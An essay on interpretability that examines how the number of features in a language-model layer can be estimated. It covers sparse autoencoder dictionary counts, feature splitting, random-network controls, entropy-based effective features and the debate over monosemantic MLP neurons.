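A layer of 4,096 dimensions can hold at least 28,000 directions that overlap by no more than 0.1. If each direction represents a feature and only one feature is active at a time, with value 1, a dot product and a threshold of one half can read every feature correctly. A linear classifier can divide at most about 8,192 points into two arbitrary halves, by Cover's count, so it would fail on almost every random division of these 28,000. The two results are compatible because reading one feature requires only an extremely sparse labelling, with one positive point in 28,000.

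A more basic difference appears when features occur together. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, notes that the classifier deals with one activation vector at a time and must give every vector in a category the same label. A photograph of a cat and a dog would belong to both the cat cloud and the dog cloud, so no classifier could put all the cats on one side and all the dogs on the other, and counting separable categories would no longer make sense. A layer can still store both features in that photograph's vector, and two separate readouts can find them. Sparse-recovery bounds apply to recovering features in this way, where the number of features active together matters.

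Conversely, a layer can have the highest possible capacity for balanced labels and represent very little about each input. If it gave each of 2,000 animal categories a single point in 1,000 dimensions, it would keep no information about an animal's pose, size or colour. These properties are features, but a classifier that only has to name the animal should ignore them. Making categories more compact can therefore raise capacity while reducing the number of features the layer represents.

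A layer could avoid this trade-off by using the same directions for pose and size in every category. In the earlier example, 10 shared directions could represent 10 such properties and still leave room for 1,980 categories. In the networks that Cohen and colleagues studied, the categories' directions of variation instead became less alike after the first layers, perhaps because the networks' only task was to name the object.

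## Estimating how many features a trained layer holds

A researcher measuring manifold capacity chooses the categories and collects examples of each. But counting features requires first knowing what they are, and nobody has a list of them for a trained language model.

The activations alone do not determine the number of features, *n*, because many lists of features fit them. Suppose a researcher records a million activation vectors from a layer with 4,096 dimensions. The layer's 4,096 axes reconstruct every vector exactly, but nearly all of them are active each time. A list of the million vectors themselves is also exact and needs only one active entry per vector. Many other lists lie between these extremes, trading length against the number of active entries. Every estimate of *n* therefore depends on a further assumption about what a feature is.

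### Counting the entries of a dictionary

The most direct estimate is the number of latents in a sparse autoencoder. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) made this method prominent. In it, the researchers studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to about 131,000 latents and focused on one with 4,096, eight times the number of neurons. Its latents were much easier to interpret than the neurons.

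In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) then trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model. Many latents were dead, meaning they were never active over a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
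| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

In all three SAEs, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, so a live latent in the largest one was active, on average, on fewer than one token in 39,000. If the latents were the model's features, *n* would be about 12 million and *k* at most 300. Ignoring constants, the compressed-sensing formula *k* ln(*n*/*k*) then gives a width of about 3,200. Anthropic has not published the model's width, but layers of a few thousand dimensions are common, so these numbers are at least possible. A linear readout guaranteed to work for every combination of 300 features would need far more dimensions.

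The number of live latents in the table shows no sign of levelling off. It more than quadrupled from the second SAE to the third, while the total number of latents grew eightfold. The large share of dead latents does not mean that the SAE had run out of features to find, because a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90% chance of looking dead in this sample. The share of dead latents also depends on the training method. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and reported that only 7% were dead.

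A larger dictionary mostly adds latents for rarer concepts. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and compared the results with how often each concept appears in text. A concept was more likely than not to have its own latent once its frequency exceeded roughly one divided by the number of live latents. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to probably include one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. The count therefore covers only concepts above some frequency, and the researchers' computing budget determines that frequency.

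### Splitting and merging

A larger dictionary can also split a concept that a smaller one represented with a single latent, which is called feature splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, and one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that encoded ordinary text. All three are interpretable, so we can't use interpretability to determine whether the layer has one base64 feature or three. Curved concepts also make features harder to count, since an SAE can cover them with almost any number of latents.

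The opposite error comes from the limit on active latents. Suppose a layer represents two on-off features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they sometimes occur together, giving (1, 1). An SAE that allows two active latents needs only those two directions. If it allows only one, it needs a third latent along the diagonal to reconstruct (1, 1) exactly, so the dictionary has three entries for two features. If the dictionary has no room for a third latent, training tilts at least one direction towards the diagonal, and that latent mixes the two features.

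Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that such mixing happens in practice when the limit on active latents is too strict and features are correlated. Too loose a limit also produced mixed latents. They argue that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active latents. This affects estimates of *k* as well as *n*, because a researcher who wants to learn how many features are active has to set the limit close to that number in advance.

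Even with the same settings, two training runs can find different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. About 30% of the latents were shared across runs.

Such overlaps can give a rough estimate of how many features the layer holds. Ecologists estimate fish populations in the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. If two dictionaries of 100,000 latents shared 30,000, and each were a random draw from the layer's features, the layer would have about 330,000. But SAEs are more likely to learn common features, which would make this figure too low, and arbitrary splits that differ between runs would make it too high. The estimate is unreliable because the size of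 either error is unknown.

### What the dictionary leaves out

The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but they could have found a much smaller share of the features. Suppose a layer has a million independent features of equal strength, and the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. A rare on-off feature's variance is nearly proportional to its frequency, so the most common 1% of these features account for roughly 68% of the variance.

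SAE papers often report a different measure, the share of the loss recovered. If deleting the activations raises a model's loss from 2 to 12, and replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction raises it to 2.2, the SAE recovers 98%. But on the scaling curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, cutting the training compute to about a twenty-fifth would also raise the loss from 2 to 2.2.

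Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, made this objection and estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time typically reduced a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. Gao and colleagues had measured a loss equivalent to 10% of GPT-4's training compute for their own SAE. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed in general but cautioned that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model. Bushnaq also noted that an SAE might capture only half or a tenth of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit, so good reconstruction does not show that the list of features is nearly complete.

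### SAEs trained on random networks

A dictionary can also look good when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on both the original and the randomised models, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. The largest model's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each of its SAEs had 262,144 latents.

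A language model described what activated each of 100 latents sampled from each SAE, then used the description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. Scores for the randomised models were often close to those for the trained ones, particularly in the larger models. Standard measures of reconstruction were also similar. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, and the descriptions then did little better than chance.

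The control suggests that the structure comes from the text. A randomised transformer still gives each word the same vector every time it appears, and later layers pass on scrambled versions of these vectors. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so even an untrained model has far more token vectors than dimensions. Only a few tokens affect any one activation vector. A latent that responds to "dog" in such a model reflects a real property of the text that the model did not learn.

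In the randomised models, latents at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. So SAEs do pick up effects of training, but the usual scores don't show how many latents reflect training. A count of learned features should at least come with the same count for a random network.

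### Effective features

Counting latents gives a latent that is active once in a million tokens the same weight as one that is active in every sentence. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, weight latents by use instead. They run a sample of inputs through an SAE and add up each latent's activations. Dividing this by the total for all latents gives the latent's share, *s*ᵢ. The number of effective features is then

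e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *s*ᵢ ln *s*ᵢ.

*H* is the entropy of the shares. If four latents have equal shares, there are four effective features. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, there are about 2.6. Dividing the number of effective features by the layer's width, *m*, gives a measure of superposition. A value above 1 means the layer has more effective features than dimensions.

Bereska and colleagues interpret e^*H* as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, which seems too strong. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features, one of which accounts for half of all activity while the others share the rest equally. The formula gives 63 effective features, but a linear decoder still needs 1,000 dimensions to read them all exactly in any combination. A value above *m* does show that the SAE is using more than *m* latents, because e^*H* cannot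 exceed the number of latents in use, but it doesn't show that those latents are the network's features.

Bereska and colleagues tested the method on toy networks, where reference values can be calculated from the weights. They trained 100 networks with 20 features and five dimensions at different levels of sparsity, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each. The resulting measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. A high correlation shows that the measure ranks networks correctly, but not that its absolute values are right.

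They also checked whether the count keeps rising as the dictionary grows, as the measured length of a coastline does with a finer ruler. In a small network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a few logical tasks, the count levelled off when the penalty for active latents was moderate. With a weak penalty it kept growing, apparently through feature splitting, and with a very strong one the latents disappeared. The plateau is encouraging, but it depended on the choice of penalty, and the network had very few features to find.

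Sparsity mattered as the theory predicts. Transformers that reversed or sorted short sequences used about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When Bereska and colleagues compressed these models below that many dimensions, performance collapsed and superposition did not increase. They attribute this to the tasks, which require the same features on nearly every input, so the features are rarely inactive and have few opportunities to share dimensions.

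The language-model estimate uses existing SAEs for Pythia-70M. In one early MLP layer, about 21,000 latents were active at some point. The paper gives the effective number as 5,600 in one place and 10,000, or 20 per neuron, in another. The "20 per neuron" evidently comes from dividing by the 512 numbers in the layer's output. The MLP has 2,048 neurons in the sense used so far, which would give about 3 or 5 per neuron. With either estimate, the SAE uses more latents than the layer has neurons, but the ratio depends heavily on whether the denominator is outputs or neurons.

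The estimate settled after about 20,000 samples. A sample of that size would miss most concepts that appear once in a million tokens, so rare concepts have little effect on the result. The number of effective features is better suited to comparing layers or networks, as Bereska and colleagues recommend, than to finding *n*.

In one comparison, adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it, sometimes increased superposition in image classifiers. A decrease might have been expected, because toy networks became more vulnerable to such inputs as superposition formed. The number of effective features rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes but fell by up to 60% with ten. Wide networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them.

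Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity adds features that help it resist attacks, while a crowded one keeps fewer, cleaner features. This explanation fits the pattern, but the measure can't fully confirm it. If adversarial training makes a network use four existing features equally instead of mostly using one, the effective number rises from 2.6 to 4 even though the network has learned no new features.

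### The argument from loss and width

Researchers can also look for signs of superposition without a dictionary. Wider language models make better predictions, and the improvement follows a regular curve. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) argue that interference between overlapping features explains much of this curve.

They used the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and controlled how many features it represented by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights. When the network represented only the most common features, the loss came from the ones it dropped, and the shape of the curve depended on how common those were. When it represented all of them, the loss was roughly proportional to 1/*m* for many distributions of feature frequency, because the squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/*m*.

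Liu, Liu and Gore then examined several families of open language models, treating each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its vector in the final layer of weights as the feature's direction. Every token had a vector of substantial length, although the tokens far outnumbered the *m* dimensions. Apart from a constant term, the loss fell almost in proportion to 1/*m*, with a fitted exponent of about 0.91.

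An exponent near 1 doesn't prove interference, since dropping features can produce the same curve. If the *i*-th feature has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*², and a layer keeps only the *m* most common, the total frequency of the dropped features is also roughly proportional to 1/*m*. But word frequencies fall more slowly, roughly as 1/*i*. With 50,000 such features, a layer that kept the top 1,000 would miss 34% of all occurrences, and one that kept the top 2,000 would miss 28%. Doubling the width would then cut the loss by about a fifth rather than half. The data therefore favour interference, though wider models usually have more layers too, so the effect of width is hard to isolate.

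The argument is much less useful for counting features. The interference between two random directions depends on *m* but not on *n*, so layers with a million and a billion features could produce curves of the same shape. The height of the curve might give some information about *n*, but only in combination with the number of active features and their importance, which are also unknown. In the part of the study that used real models, the number of features was the size of the vocabulary.

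### Do MLP neurons make dictionaries unnecessary?

Researchers turned to dictionary learning because neurons seemed uninterpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. But if most neurons in current models each have one clear function, a long list of hidden features may be unnecessary, at least in MLP layers.

Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, as small as circuits built from SAE latents. Their small size supports the same conclusion. Removing those neurons destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to make verbs agree. Neurons leave no unexplained remainder, because they are parts of the model itself. But the experiment counts only the units that one grammatical behaviour depends on, so it gives little information about how many features the layers hold in total.

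A neuron in a current language model can have a strong positive or a strong negative output, and Cammarata's essay counts these two "poles" separately. It reports that preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

On this account, most neurons that seem to mix concepts began with one idea and extended to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter pair "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that pair. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how far one looks into such weak activations and on what one counts as a single thing. Counting the jobs neurons do therefore involves the same difficulty as counting latents. The same essay reports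 that small image networks have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones have neurons for specific kinds. This resembles feature splitting.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether written descriptions of neurons are accurate. The descriptions distinguished passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulating a neuron's activity from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron. The second result is more impressive, because text about a specific topic, such as Colorado, is often easy to tell apart from random text. One neuron responds mainly to Colorado, but also occasionally to tornadoes.

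The most relevant evidence comes from neurons' outputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that an MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. If a neuron served two unrelated features in superposition, that vector would normally contain part of each feature's output. Whenever one feature activated the neuron, the neuron would also add some of the other feature's output, and other neurons would have to cancel it. Shone and Dunlap found such mixtures at a rate of about 1% or less, which is evidence against heavy superposition in MLP layers, although a weak second component might go undetected.

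Linsefors (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, mainly from theory. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also points to a count based on weights instead of activations. Goodfire's method for splitting a model's weights into simple parts found fewer active parts in the MLPs than there were neurons. Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes seemed to call for this kind of count, but its accuracy depends on the method finding the right parts.

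### Replies from the other side

One reply from those who consider superposition widespread is that the neuron results mostly describe strong activations, and weaker ones may matter more than they seem to. Tigges and colleagues call the 2.9% rise in loss from removing weak activations modest. If their model's loss were 2.0, that rise would be equivalent to losing about two thirds of the training compute, according to the scaling curve used earlier. The comparison is rough, but if it is used against SAEs, it should be applied to neurons too.

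inneratom-ai raises a different problem for mixture-of-experts models. In two such models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens sent to them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective, so much of the apparent cleanness came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. A test of the 90% estimate is planned but not yet published.

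There is also direct evidence that dictionaries contain features that single neurons do not represent. Templeton and colleagues compared their SAE features with the neurons in earlier layers of Claude 3 Sonnet. For 82% of the features, the most correlated neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. We would expect higher correlations if each feature had its own neuron.

It would be less surprising if features were combinations of neurons, and this need not involve superposition. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A model could store many more facts than it has neurons this way, just as four neurons for colours and four for shapes can represent 16 coloured shapes. Whether the MLP then holds more features than neurons depends on whether each combination counts as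 a feature.

### Why the residual stream is different

Even if each neuron represented only one concept, the directions neurons write in would have to overlap in the residual stream, because they outnumber its dimensions. In Qwen3-32B, each MLP layer has 25,600 neurons writing into a stream with 5,120 dimensions, or five neurons per dimension. The overlaps could be small, since the Welch bound only requires the largest to be at least 0.0125 for directions of length 1. Other layers add more directions, but adding up the neurons of all 64 layers could overcount them, because neurons in different layers may write the same concept in the same direction.

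Linsefors therefore expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, is on the other side of the dispute but makes a similar distinction in *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He describes MLPs as already fairly sparse and tractable, but expects the residual stream to need something like the block-sparse dictionaries used for curved concepts. The 12 million live latents in Claude 3 Sonnet came from the residual stream, so clean neurons in an MLP do not contradict that count.

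A more basic objection applies to any count of directions in the stream. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Two other vectors each produced their own task, but their sum produced an unrelated third task. If a model's own features behaved like this, one direction could stand for several concepts, and counting directions would underestimate the number of concepts. However, Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the results show that a model can respond to directions in a highly nonlinear way, but not how often it stores its own concepts like that.
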